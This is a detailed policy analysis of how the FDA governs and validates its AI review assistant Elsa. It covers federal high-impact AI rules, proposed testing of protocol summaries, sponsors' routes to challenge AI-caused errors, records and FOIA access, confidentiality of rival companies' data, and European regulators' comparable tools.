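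### Who is responsible in December 2026

In February 2026, an FDA employee who works on AI governance described two bodies at a meeting, an AI Internal Council and an AI Policy Council. This comes from Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance* (2026), a machine-written summary of the meeting, so the details could be wrong. The names suggest that the Internal Council handles the agency's own tools and the Policy Council handles its policy on industry's tools. The councils' members, powers and decisions do not appear to be public.

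By July, departures had left it unclear who led the FDA's AI work. HHS partly resolved this on 8 September, when it filled four senior posts, as Associated Press' *FDA fills four senior roles* (2026) reported. Jared Seehafer became the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. The other three appointees were already acting heads of the drug, biologics and tobacco centres, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

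Seehafer sets the agency's strategy and priorities for technology, software and AI. Edwards (2026), in *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*, writes that he had advised the FDA since August 2025 and had co-founded and run Enzyme, which makes compliance software for the life sciences. He therefore knows how companies prepare the files that Elsa reads. HHS presented the post as part of an effort to speed up the "responsible adoption" of AI. In describing the job, Edwards does not mention testing Elsa or withdrawing it if it performs badly.

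Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Kyle Diamantas's resignation as acting commissioner took effect on 4 December. Sara Brenner replaced him, becoming the third person to lead the FDA in 2026. Gardner reports that some analysts doubt the agency will get a permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends. As of early December, Seehafer is the official most clearly answerable for Elsa, with Brenner above him. It isn't clear who, if anyone, has taken over the chief AI officer's duties.

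HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) gives the department's AI Governance Board oversight of all major AI decisions in HHS, including those at the FDA. The deputy secretary leads the board, which must meet at least twice a year. Elsa's launch and three later major changes all took place between June 2025 and May 2026. If the board met only twice in that period, it could not have discussed each of them shortly before it happened, but it may hold extra meetings.

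Officials can act quickly when they want to. HHS cut off Claude within days of the president's order. This seems to be the only publicly known case of officials withdrawing a model that FDA reviewers relied on, and they did so for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### The federal rule on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its current memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), mostly encourages agencies to adopt AI faster. The strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety.

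Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for every high-impact use. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI. The table shows what the practices would require if they applied to Elsa.

| Minimum practice | What the FDA would have to do | What is public about Elsa |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the tool under realistic conditions and plan for its risks | A pilot with no published error rate, and a test framework with no published scores |
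| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, measured benefits, data quality, possible harms and costs | A privacy assessment, but apparently no wider one |
| Ongoing monitoring | Keep testing, and look for changes in the tool or in how staff use it | No results |
| Training | Train and assess users periodically on this particular tool | Training sessions, voluntary as of July 2025 |
| Human oversight | Match the oversight to the use and add a fail-safe where practicable | A statement that experts verify every stage |
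| Remedies | Offer affected people timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate | No procedure specific to AI |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | A promise to improve Elsa using staff feedback |

Using a model owned by a company such as Google does not exempt an agency from testing it. When officials cannot inspect the model's code or data, OMB tells them to query the model and examine its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back.

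The impact assessment would probably reveal the most about Elsa. The FDA would have to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare it with the existing process. It has not publicly done this for the time Elsa saves. Someone in the agency who did not help develop Elsa would review the assessment, and a named official would then read the reviewer's comments and sign to accept the risk. Having to sign would give the official a personal reason to ask for an error rate.

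OMB also requires reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing Elsa's main model and connecting Elsa to more than 40 data sources would both seem to qualify.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer of the department, HHS, certifies them. Elsa is open to the whole FDA, so it could not qualify, though a single division's experiment with an agent might. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, so Seehafer could not grant Elsa a waiver. HHS must tell OMB about each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary, or state publicly that it has none. In September 2025 HHS was still planning its waiver procedure. No waiver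 for an FDA review tool appears to be public, but Elsa would need one only if HHS considered it high-impact.

### Whether an assistive tool falls outside the rule

The FDA describes Elsa as an aid and says that people make the decisions. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so that description alone does not exempt Elsa. The exemption comes from the words "a principal basis", because OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

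Whether Elsa qualifies therefore depends on how a reviewer uses it. Suppose one reviewer reads a protocol's safety section and then asks Elsa whether the visit numbers match. If Elsa gets this wrong, the reviewer still knows what the section contains. A second reviewer, with three protocols due that week, reads only Elsa's summary of the safety section and raises no objection. That summary is then a principal basis for letting the trial start, even though a person made the decision. Both reviewers used the same tool under the same policy, so distinguishing the two cases would require a record of which documents each reviewer opened.

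The 30-day default for INDs makes this harder to see, because a line missing from a summary can affect the outcome without anyone writing a decision based on it. OMB's definition of risks from AI covers this kind of harm, including when AI "merely informs" a decision or nobody notices that a decision took place. But the seven practices apply only when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision.

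OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis and the medical functions of devices, but not drug review. The closest category is probably the adjudication of requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits", for which OMB gives loans and public housing as examples. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing. OMB does not clearly require this for unlisted uses, so HHS could leave Elsa out of the high-impact category without publishing a reason.

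### What the department's inventory shows

The 2025 edition of HHS's yearly inventory of its AI uses has nearly 450 entries. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that HHS had labelled only two of them high-impact. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children, and the other checks identities for Medicare and Medicaid systems. Neither belongs to the FDA, so HHS does not treat Elsa or any other FDA review tool in the inventory as high-impact.

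The department presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Two of them extract information from documents about migrant children, including children separated from their parents. HHS reasoned that these tools were "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that their output was not a principal basis for decisions. The same reasoning would exempt Elsa when it extracts the safety tests from a protocol, but in both cases it does not account for information the tool misses.

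Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, and noted that its justifications were two sentences long. Other departments apply the label far more often, to 23% of uses at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. NASA applied it to one of its 425 uses, so a low count can reflect the kind of work an agency does, but that explanation is less convincing for a health department. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

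The FDA's tools did not carry the equivalent labels under the previous administration either. In 2024, HHS labelled only four AI uses as affecting rights or safety, and all four belonged to other parts of the department. The FDA software in that year's inventory included *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support*, which rates the risk in field alert reports and helps decide how urgently someone looks at them. Companies file these reports when they find quality problems, such as possible contamination, in drugs they have already distributed. The inventory entry describes the tool as keeping a human in the loop.

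HHS could include test results in the inventory. The entry for a research tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, according to FedScoop. The figure doesn't show what counted as "successful," but it is more than the FDA has released about Elsa. Only one entry in the inventory gave the location of its privacy assessment.

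An annual list also goes out of date quickly. Government Executive (2026) counted 25 uses of Claude across the federal inventories, most of them at the State Department and HHS, and HHS cut off its staff's access to Claude in March. The FDA had retired none of its listed uses, according to the counts in Fierce Biotech. That isn't necessarily a sign of weak control, because many of the tools are new, but the list offers no evidence that anyone has stopped a tool for performing badly.

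HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* promises especially stringent controls for high-impact AI. It suggests measuring success partly by the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments. With two such uses, the department could reach 100% by completing two assessments, without assessing Elsa. In the same document, the deputy secretary at the time wrote that HHS would use AI to accelerate drug approvals at the FDA. A tool that speeds up approvals seems very likely to have a significant effect on health.

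### Auditors, Congress and outside researchers

The HHS inspector general has opened the only formal inquiry that clearly covers the FDA's AI tools. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the department's growing reliance on AI as the reason for the audit. *HHS OIG Updates Work Plan to Include HHS AI Audit* (2026), a July notice from the law firm Hooper Lundy, says the audit aims to determine whether HHS has set up AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. Auditors could ask why HHS left the FDA's tools out of the high-impact category and whether anyone documented the decision, but they might not test any of the tools' summaries. An inspector general can demand internal records but cannot order the FDA to switch Elsa off, and audits of this size usually take a year or more.

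GAO has similar access and also acts by making recommendations. In a February 2026 report on the FDA, GAO covered funding, staffing and responsibilities, and noted problems with the information systems that collect safety and quality complaints. The report did not evaluate Elsa, and GAO does not appear to have published a separate review of the tool. Such a review would fit GAO's existing work, since the FDA's oversight of medical products has been on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009.

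Congress has heard about the FDA's AI mainly from the officials who promote it. In April 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the House Ways and Means Committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells. The figure does not show how often they used the tools or for what, but it weakens the argument that AI is marginal to reviews. A House health hearing in September 2025 dealt with AI in health care generally. The hearing's briefing memo cited a think tank's report on AI in federal health agencies, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025). No committee report on Elsa's accuracy seems to be public.

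Congress has more power than the auditors because it can change the law or the budget. The user-fee programme expires in September 2027, and lawmakers could require the FDA to publish Elsa's error rates as a condition of renewing it.

Independent researchers can publish their findings freely, but they cannot use Elsa, and their results for other models may not apply to it because Elsa uses the FDA's own prompts, filters and document libraries. The FDA could let outsiders test Elsa without giving them confidential files, for example by running it on the public protocols that researchers have already used and releasing the answers.

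### The standard the FDA proposed for companies

In January 2025, five months before launching Elsa, the FDA proposed a way for companies to show that their own AI can be trusted. The draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applies when a company uses AI to produce information or data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s AI-Assisted Review* (2025), a law firm's commentary published the month Elsa launched, mentions the draft alongside Elsa.

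The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, describes exactly what the AI will do, and assesses the risk. It then writes a plan for testing the AI, carries out the plan, reports the results and decides whether the AI is good enough for that job.

Risk depends on model influence, which is how much the AI's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision would do. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use AI to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital. If the AI alone makes the choice, both influence and consequence are high, so the company needs strong evidence.

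OMB's memo requires all seven practices when AI is a principal basis for a decision, and none of them otherwise. The FDA's draft sets requirements by degree, so the owner of a tool with a modest influence on a decision that could injure someone still has to produce some evidence. Under the FDA's approach, calling a tool assistive would reduce the amount of testing but not eliminate it.

The framework still seems to be a draft. PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that the FDA had not changed its policies on companies' use of AI, and Fakhouri said that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. In November the FDA still said it was advancing a regulatory framework for AI. Even a final version would not be legally binding, though companies usually follow FDA guidance because ignoring it invites questions.

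### Applying the seven steps to Elsa

Suppose the FDA applied its framework to one use of Elsa, summarising the safety monitoring in a protocol for a first trial in humans.

| Step | What the FDA would have to produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | "Does the monitoring cover the harms seen in animals, and do the stopping rules protect participants?" |
| 2. Define the use | A statement that Elsa lists every safety test, visit and stopping rule in the current protocol, and whether the reviewer also reads the original |
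| 3. Assess the risk | A rating of Elsa's influence on the reviewer and of the harm a missed test could do |
| 4. Plan the test | A set of protocols, expert answers, and pass marks fixed in advance |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Counts of omitted, invented, misdated and outdated items |
| 6. Report the results | The counts, the model and prompts tested, and any departures from the plan |
| 7. Decide | A signed decision to allow, restrict or reject this use |

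The second step is harder than it looks because "Elsa assists reviewers" does not describe a use precisely enough to test. Elsa's influence is low if the reviewer reads the whole safety section first, but high if the reviewer starts from the summary and looks up a few citations. The consequence of an error is high either way, since participants may go without the test that would have shown their livers were failing.

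For the fourth step, the FDA has files that outside researchers lack, including protocols that reviewers put on clinical hold because of poor monitoring, so the test could include dangerous protocols as well as sound ones. Two experts would separately list the safety items in each protocol and settle their differences before anyone saw Elsa's answers. The sample should include scanned files and protocols with several amendments, because the software is most likely to make mistakes on these.

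The number of protocols needed to test a tool depends on the pass mark. Suppose the FDA will accept a tool whose summaries omit a stopping rule for fewer than 1% of protocols. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no omissions in n protocols would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So the agency would need 299 protocols with no omissions to be 95% confident that the rate was under 1%. If it found one omission, it would need 473. Finding no omissions in 15 protocols, the number in the GPT-4o test described earlier, would be consistent with a rate as high as 18% at the same confidence level.

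If two experts each spent an hour per protocol, marking 299 protocols would take about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. That is a reasonable amount of work for an agency that expects to use the tool on every protocol it receives. Most of the work would be reusable, because the expert answers stay valid when the model changes. REN Bench could run the same protocols through each new version of Elsa. REN Bench may already contain something like this, in which case the FDA would mainly have to publish the results.

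Because people often miss errors in AI text, the FDA would have to test Elsa and also compare what reviewers find with and without its summary. If Elsa failed, the FDA could still keep it by using one of the options the draft guidance gives companies, such as adding other evidence or narrowing the use. For example, the FDA could require reviewers to read the stopping rules in the original and use the summary only for the routine visit schedule.

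### Equal standards or lighter ones

One reason for equal standards is that a participant whose liver fails because nobody noticed a missing test suffers the same harm whether the FDA's software or the company's made the mistake. A fault in Elsa can also affect every protocol that reviewers run through it, while a faulty model at one company affects only that company's drugs. And the agency will find it harder to demand error rates from companies while it keeps its own private. When Elsa was launched, Law360 reported concerns about its training and accuracy, and quoted one critic as saying "We just don't have answers to any of those questions."

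The main argument for lighter standards is that Elsa mostly rearranges documents that the reviewer can open. A company's AI may create evidence, for example by predicting which participants are at risk, and the reviewer has no original document to check the prediction against. Companies also have a financial stake in a favourable answer, which reviewers don't. Testing every prompt and agent to the standard of a 299-protocol study would take more time than the tools save, and people who summarise protocols by hand leave things out too.

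Holding the FDA to the same standard as companies would exempt much of what Elsa does. The draft guidance excludes companies' use of AI for internal workflows and for drafting submissions, so long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. By that standard, the FDA would need to provide evidence for a list of safety tests that a reviewer relies on, but not for meeting notes or a first draft of a routine letter. This seems the most sensible place to draw the line, because it requires testing where an omission could hurt someone and exempts most clerical work.

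If the FDA tests Elsa lightly because it is a drafting aid, the agency needs to check regularly that staff still use it as one. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency was not using AI for enforcement or external communications. At the conference in May 2026, however, officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, according to Turow.

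## What sponsors and the public can see and challenge

A company can challenge a mistake in a review only if it finds out about the mistake. The FDA gives companies its reasons when it stops a trial or refuses a drug, but no rule appears to require the agency to mention AI. An AI error that hurt the company is therefore much more likely to be discovered than one that helped it.

### When the mistake hurts the company

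Suppose a new drug damaged dogs' livers at 50 mg/kg but not at 10 mg/kg. To find a safe first dose for people, the company divides 10 mg/kg by 1.8, the usual conversion from dog to human, and then by 10 as a safety margin. This gives about 33 mg for a 60 kg person, and the company proposes 30 mg. Elsa's summary wrongly reports liver damage at 10 mg/kg, so the highest harmless dose appears to be 2 mg/kg, the next lower dose tested. The same calculation now gives about 7 mg. The reviewer relies on the summary and concludes that the proposed dose is more than four times too high, and the FDA imposes a clinical hold.

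If the hold letter wrongly cites liver damage at 10 mg/kg, the company can find the mistake by checking its own study report. It can ask for a call or a meeting, point to the correct table and send a formal reply, which the FDA has 30 days to answer. The company might lose a month or two, and it would probably never learn whether a person or a language model had misread the table.

A company that receives a vague FDA letter, saying only that the animal data do not support the dose, might run a new study to solve a problem that does not exist. Chew, Hauke and Snyder (2026), in *AI At The FDA*, advise companies to ask in writing for the basis of any puzzling request and to keep a dated log of every exchange. They also suggest asking the FDA to preserve the AI output and the reviewer's reasons for relying on it. They expect particular trouble with new kinds of treatment, such as psychedelics,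 because Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, may give too much weight to older drugs or misinterpret an unfamiliar endpoint.

Companies may already be receiving letters like this. In *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Eglovitch (2025) quotes Nathan Brown, a lawyer at Akin, as saying that some feedback "does not make sense" and that perhaps the reviewer did not write it. That is only a suspicion, since an overworked reviewer can write a confusing letter without AI. Brown advised companies to discuss the use of AI with the FDA before a review starts, when no deadline is running.

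If the review division stands by its decision, the company can appeal to a more senior official through formal dispute resolution. The FDA aims to answer these appeals within 30 days. The official reviews the same file the division had, so the company cannot introduce a new study on appeal.

Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato (2025), in *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, predicted that AI would come up in such appeals if companies knew that reviewers had used it. Objecting only to the use of AI would probably be a weak argument. According to RAPS, Elsa displays a notice that it is not a "decision maker" and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions, so the FDA can reply that a person made the decision. The company has a much stronger case if it shows that the hold letter contradicts the study report, which it can do without mentioning AI.

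### Going to court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. A hold based on liver damage that the study did not find could fail that test, whether a person or an AI tool misread the study. The company would also have to show that the error mattered. If the FDA had another sound reason for the hold, such as a protocol without liver tests, the court could leave the hold in place.

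A company that has received a complete response letter usually can't sue right away, because courts generally review only final decisions and the letter leaves the company free to fix the application and resubmit it. To get a final decision, the company can request a hearing under 21 CFR 314.200, but the FDA can deny the request if it sees no real dispute about the facts. Most companies have good reason to resubmit instead, since the FDA aims to decide on a resubmission within six months and they will need the same reviewers for their next drug.

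A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers the record the agency had when it decided, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). Chew and colleagues argue that this record should include any AI output that influenced the decision. But agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the record they give a court, so a company challenging a decision might see the reviewer's memo but not the AI summary the reviewer used.

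No court appears to have ruled on an FDA decision that relied on Elsa. The closest case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, and the government ended more than 1,400 grants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), the plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the government had acted arbitrarily by ending grants en masse without considering each one.

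The plaintiffs won in May 2026. The judge found that the grant terminations had no basis in the relevant statute and violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). A drug company challenging a mistaken hold could rarely use those grounds, because the FDA clearly has the power to impose holds. The judge's comments on AI would help it more. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, the judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and found that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. By the same reasoning, the FDA could not avoid responsibility for a bad decision by blaming Elsa.

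### Whether the AI summary still exists

The company needs the summary to prove that Elsa caused the mistake, but the FDA may already have deleted it lawfully. The National Archives sets the rules on which government records agencies must keep. It addressed AI in a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

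Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an AI answer is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it. A summary that a reviewer saves in an agency system and relies on for a decision is probably a record, but an answer that an employee reads and never uses probably isn't.

However, the memo also describes "intermediary" records, which employees use to create a later record. An agency may destroy them as soon as the later record exists. If the FDA treats Elsa's summary as an intermediary record, it can delete the summary and keep the reviewer's memo, including any mistake the reviewer copied from the summary. The FDA could keep the summary longer, and the memo supports doing so because record-keeping policies must protect the legal rights of people affected by an agency's actions. The FDA also has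 to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so a company that suspects an AI error should ask early.

Logs of what staff typed and what Elsa retrieved have even less protection. Under the memo, a log is not necessarily a federal record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation.

Asking Elsa the same question again is a poor substitute for the saved summary, because the answer can vary and the model may have changed. HHS's privacy assessment of Elsa lists Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Titan Embeddings as the models in use at the time, but a company cannot learn from it which one summarised its dog study. HHS has since cut off Claude, so the FDA may be unable to rerun the query on the same model.

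### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but one exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Another includes the deliberative-process privilege, which lets an agency withhold internal advice and drafts that preceded a decision. The privilege is meant to let officials speak frankly, for example by telling a colleague that a trial looks weak before they have finished checking it.

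A reviewer's prompt to Elsa might well qualify for the deliberative process privilege, since it can reveal what the reviewer was worried about. It is less clear whether Elsa's answer would qualify. The privilege generally does not protect plain facts, such as the doses in a dog study, but courts have sometimes protected factual summaries because an official's choice of facts can reveal the official's thinking. That argument is weaker if the software chose the facts, although the FDA could reply that the reviewer's prompt guided the choice.

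One lawsuit may test how much the FDA has to release. In September 2025 the Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group, asked the agency for documents and communications about any use of Elsa in a possible safety review of the abortion pill mifepristone (Center for Reproductive Rights, 2025). The FDA's response was due on 3 November 2025, but the Center's *FDA FOIA* (2025) lists the request as in active litigation, which is too long a wait for a drug company that has to resolve a problem within 30 days.

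The FDA also uses AI to process these requests. Turow reports that Elsa helps staff determine whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application, which affects what they can release. If Elsa wrongly finds an acknowledgement, the agency could reveal a confidential project, and if it misses one, the agency could withhold records that the requester is entitled to see. Hogan Lovells reports that an FDA official said AI had made processing roughly 85% more efficient.

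### When the mistake helps the company

Now suppose the drug did damage dogs' livers at 10 mg/kg, but Elsa's summary reports damage only at 50 mg/kg. The reviewer sees no problem with a 30 mg starting dose, the FDA sends a "safe to proceed" notification or lets the 30 days run out, and the trial begins. Either way, the company doesn't receive the FDA's reasoning about the dog study to compare with its own. Even if it suspected an error, it would have little reason to complain.

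If the FDA misread a dog study, the ethics board might notice, because it reads the protocol and the investigator brochure independently. A trial doctor who knows the animal results might also question the dose. Otherwise, the first sign could be a participant with liver damage. Even then, investigators would look for a fault in the drug or the protocol before they considered that the FDA might have misread the study.

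Outsiders can see more information once the FDA approves a drug. For drugs with a new active ingredient, US law requires the agency to publish its review documents within 30 days of approval, with confidential information removed.

| Record | What the company sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start a trial | A notification, or nothing | Normally nothing |
| Clinical hold letter | The full letter | Normally nothing |
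| Complete response letter | The full letter | Sometimes a redacted copy |
| Reviews of an approved new drug | The published copy | The published copy |
| Elsa's prompts, answers and search logs | Nothing by default | Nothing by default |

A researcher could compare a published review with a journal article about the same trial and notice any differences in the numbers. A rival company has the expertise to do this and a commercial reason to try. But if Elsa left out two cases of liver failure and the reviewer repeated the omission, the published review will omit them too. A reader would need the full trial report or the patient data to notice.

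A person who found such an error could send the FDA a citizen petition, a formal request that almost anyone can file. Forcing the agency to act would be much harder, because a court will hear a case only from someone with a sufficient stake in it. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed mifepristone lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decisions on it. The FDA is therefore in the best position to find wrongly favourable summaries, by auditing them against the original files.

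### Refusal letters and the transparency roadmap

Publishing complete response letters would let outsiders check some of the FDA's reasoning on drugs it has refused, which companies often omit from their own announcements. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases reflected 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusal, or about 14%.

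The FDA used to publish complete response letters only after approving the drug, if at all. It released about 200 in July 2025 and another 89 that September. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, the September batch concerned pending or withdrawn applications, and the agency promised to publish future letters "promptly".

Companies objected to the FDA's policy of publishing complete response letters. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) argues that the policy appears to violate the agency's own confidentiality rules. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed manufacturer petitioned for notice and a chance to respond before the FDA released a letter, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*. The firm also argued that the agency should stop publishing the letters immediately,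 Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported.

The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters that April, confirmed the pause in July and resumed days later. It planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion to release the letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports that Makary had also asked Congress for explicit authority. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again by 12 November.

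Publishing refusal letters could help expose AI errors, because each company normally sees only its own letter. If Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, repeatedly misread the same kind of table, ten companies might each receive one odd sentence and treat it as an isolated slip. A researcher with all ten letters could notice the pattern. Published refusals would not, however, reveal mistakes that helped a company.

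Only weeks earlier, the FDA's roadmap *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2 October 2026) had presented disclosure of the letters as standing practice. According to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026), the roadmap's five areas are complete response letters, the progress of trial and marketing applications, alternatives to older laboratory methods, patient labelling, and inspection records. They do not include disclosure of AI use in reviews.

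Another plan in the roadmap could help expose wrongly favourable summaries. The FDA intends to publish clinical study reports, which are companies' detailed accounts of their trials, for approved applications. It also intends to test wider release of trial data. Researchers could then check whether a review had left out a death or a case of liver failure, but only after approval, when patients might already be taking the drug.

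The roadmap would add less transparency for trial protocols. The FDA is encouraging companies to announce that they have filed an IND, and it notes that companies or others already disclose about 96% of novel drug filings. The public can learn from an announcement that a trial application exists, but not how the FDA reviewed the dose.

### Keeping rival companies' data apart

The FDA may not use one company's confidential application in its review of another's unless an exception applies, such as permission from the data's owner. Other laws bar the agency from revealing trade secrets and make it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authorisation.

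Searching many files could break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose company A has an unpublished study in which its compound damaged dogs' livers, and company B files an IND for a similar compound. A reviewer asks Elsa what liver problems this type of compound causes, and the search finds A's study because its meaning matches the question. The reviewer then asks B for extra liver tests, which B must pay for because of data it cannot see or dispute. B may also guess that a competitor's compound caused liver problems. A never learns that its study influenced the decision. If A's results had been reassuring, B might have avoided a test that A had to pay for.

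It would be hard to tell a reviewer to ignore A's study when it might protect the people in B's trial. Reviewers already cannot help remembering earlier applications. But a search can produce exact results from files they have never handled, and HALO makes such searches much easier.

The FDA says that Elsa does not train on companies' submissions. This reduces the risk that the model will memorise one company's study and repeat it later, but a search can still retrieve the study and give the model its text when a reviewer asks a question. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* raises the question of whether the AI must "forget" one company's data before it moves on to another's application. A model that isn't trained on the data does not retain it after the conversation ends, but it can retrieve the same file again in the next one.

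The agency also separates data by centre, but this doesn't keep A's and B's files apart, because both companies filed with the drug centre. Its other safeguard is to log queries so they can be traced. The log could show that a search about B had opened A's file, but someone has to check it, and A has no reason to ask for a check.

A stricter system would limit each search to the application under review, public documents and any files the company has permission to use. A reviewer who needed more for safety reasons could request it, and a second official would record why. The FDA could test this limit by putting an invented toxicity finding in a dummy application and asking Elsa about a similar compound in another application. If the invented finding appeared in the answer, the limit would have failed without exposing any company's secrets.

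### Whether to disclose AI use in each review

Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that the agency should tell industry how reviewers use AI. Companies could then add data labels and other information to help both the reviewer and the AI assistant. Her argument is mainly about efficiency, and general descriptions of how the tool is used would satisfy much of her request.

Fairness is a stronger reason for disclosure in each review. A company that knows Elsa summarised its dog study can check that part of the FDA's reasoning closely and ask the agency to keep the summary. The FDA also questions companies about their own AI. In July 2025, Akin's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* described a concern that Elsa might not have met the validation and openness standards the agency expects of others.

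The main risk of disclosure is that companies would write their submissions to suit Elsa, the FDA's AI tool. Knowing the exact prompts would help them do this much more than knowing that Elsa had compared two versions of a protocol. The FDA could keep the prompts confidential and disclose the comparison only with its decision, so that the company could not use the information to influence that review. Companies would still learn something for their next application.

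Disclosure could also encourage pointless appeals, with companies blaming Elsa for unfavorable decisions. Some reviewers might avoid a useful tool so that they don't have to defend it. Disclosure takes staff time, too. According to Life Science Leader, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency didn't publish refusal letters during his tenure because removing confidential information would have taken too many people.

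A short form would take much less work than redacting letters. If ten specialists on each of the 157 original marketing applications filed in fiscal year 2025 had each spent 15 minutes on the form, the total would have been about 390 hours, or roughly a fifth of one employee's working year. The FDA receives far more protocols and amendments, so for those the software would have to fill in most of the form from its own logs.

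To be useful, the form would need to name the task, the model and the documents searched, and state whether the reviewer had read the original. If more than 90% of reviewers use AI tools, as Kennedy told Congress, nearly every form would carry a label that said only "AI used". Brown made a similar complaint about the FDA's claim that 70% of its staff use Elsa: "I don't know what that means exactly." For the dog study, the form might record that Elsa had summarised the liver findings and that the toxicologist had not opened the full report, so the company would know which table to check.

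Fakhouri expects the FDA to become more open about its use of AI, but only if someone in its leadership wants it to. That decision would now probably fall to Seehafer.

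## How regulators outside the United States use and control AI

European regulators also use AI to search and compare medicines files, mostly with narrower tools than Elsa, and they have published more about how some of those tools work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has released accuracy scores for its main search tool. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explained why it ruled out a fully generative tool for assessing trials. Neither agency seems to have published how many safety problems its assessors miss with and without AI.

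### How European regulators share the work

The EMA coordinates reviews, but national agencies supply most of the assessors. When a company applies to sell a drug across the European Union, the EMA's committee for human medicines appoints two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment. They normally come from different countries and have separate teams. The other members comment, the committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

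In the EU, national authorities decide whether a clinical trial may start. If a trial runs in several EU countries, one country's authority leads the scientific assessment for the rest. The EMA influences protocols mainly through scientific advice, which a company can request before a trial to learn whether its design is likely to be acceptable. The agency built its first AI search tool for the letters that contain this advice.

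### Scientific Explorer

The tool, Scientific Explorer, went into use on 4 March 2024. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), a language model answers a fixed set of tested questions about each letter, and the software makes the answers searchable. An assessor advising on a complex trial can search the answers or the full text for earlier cases with a similar statistical problem, then open those letters. The language model is a private version of an OpenAI model, and all processing takes place on servers in the EU. The EMA says it does not use the tool to write text for the procedure.

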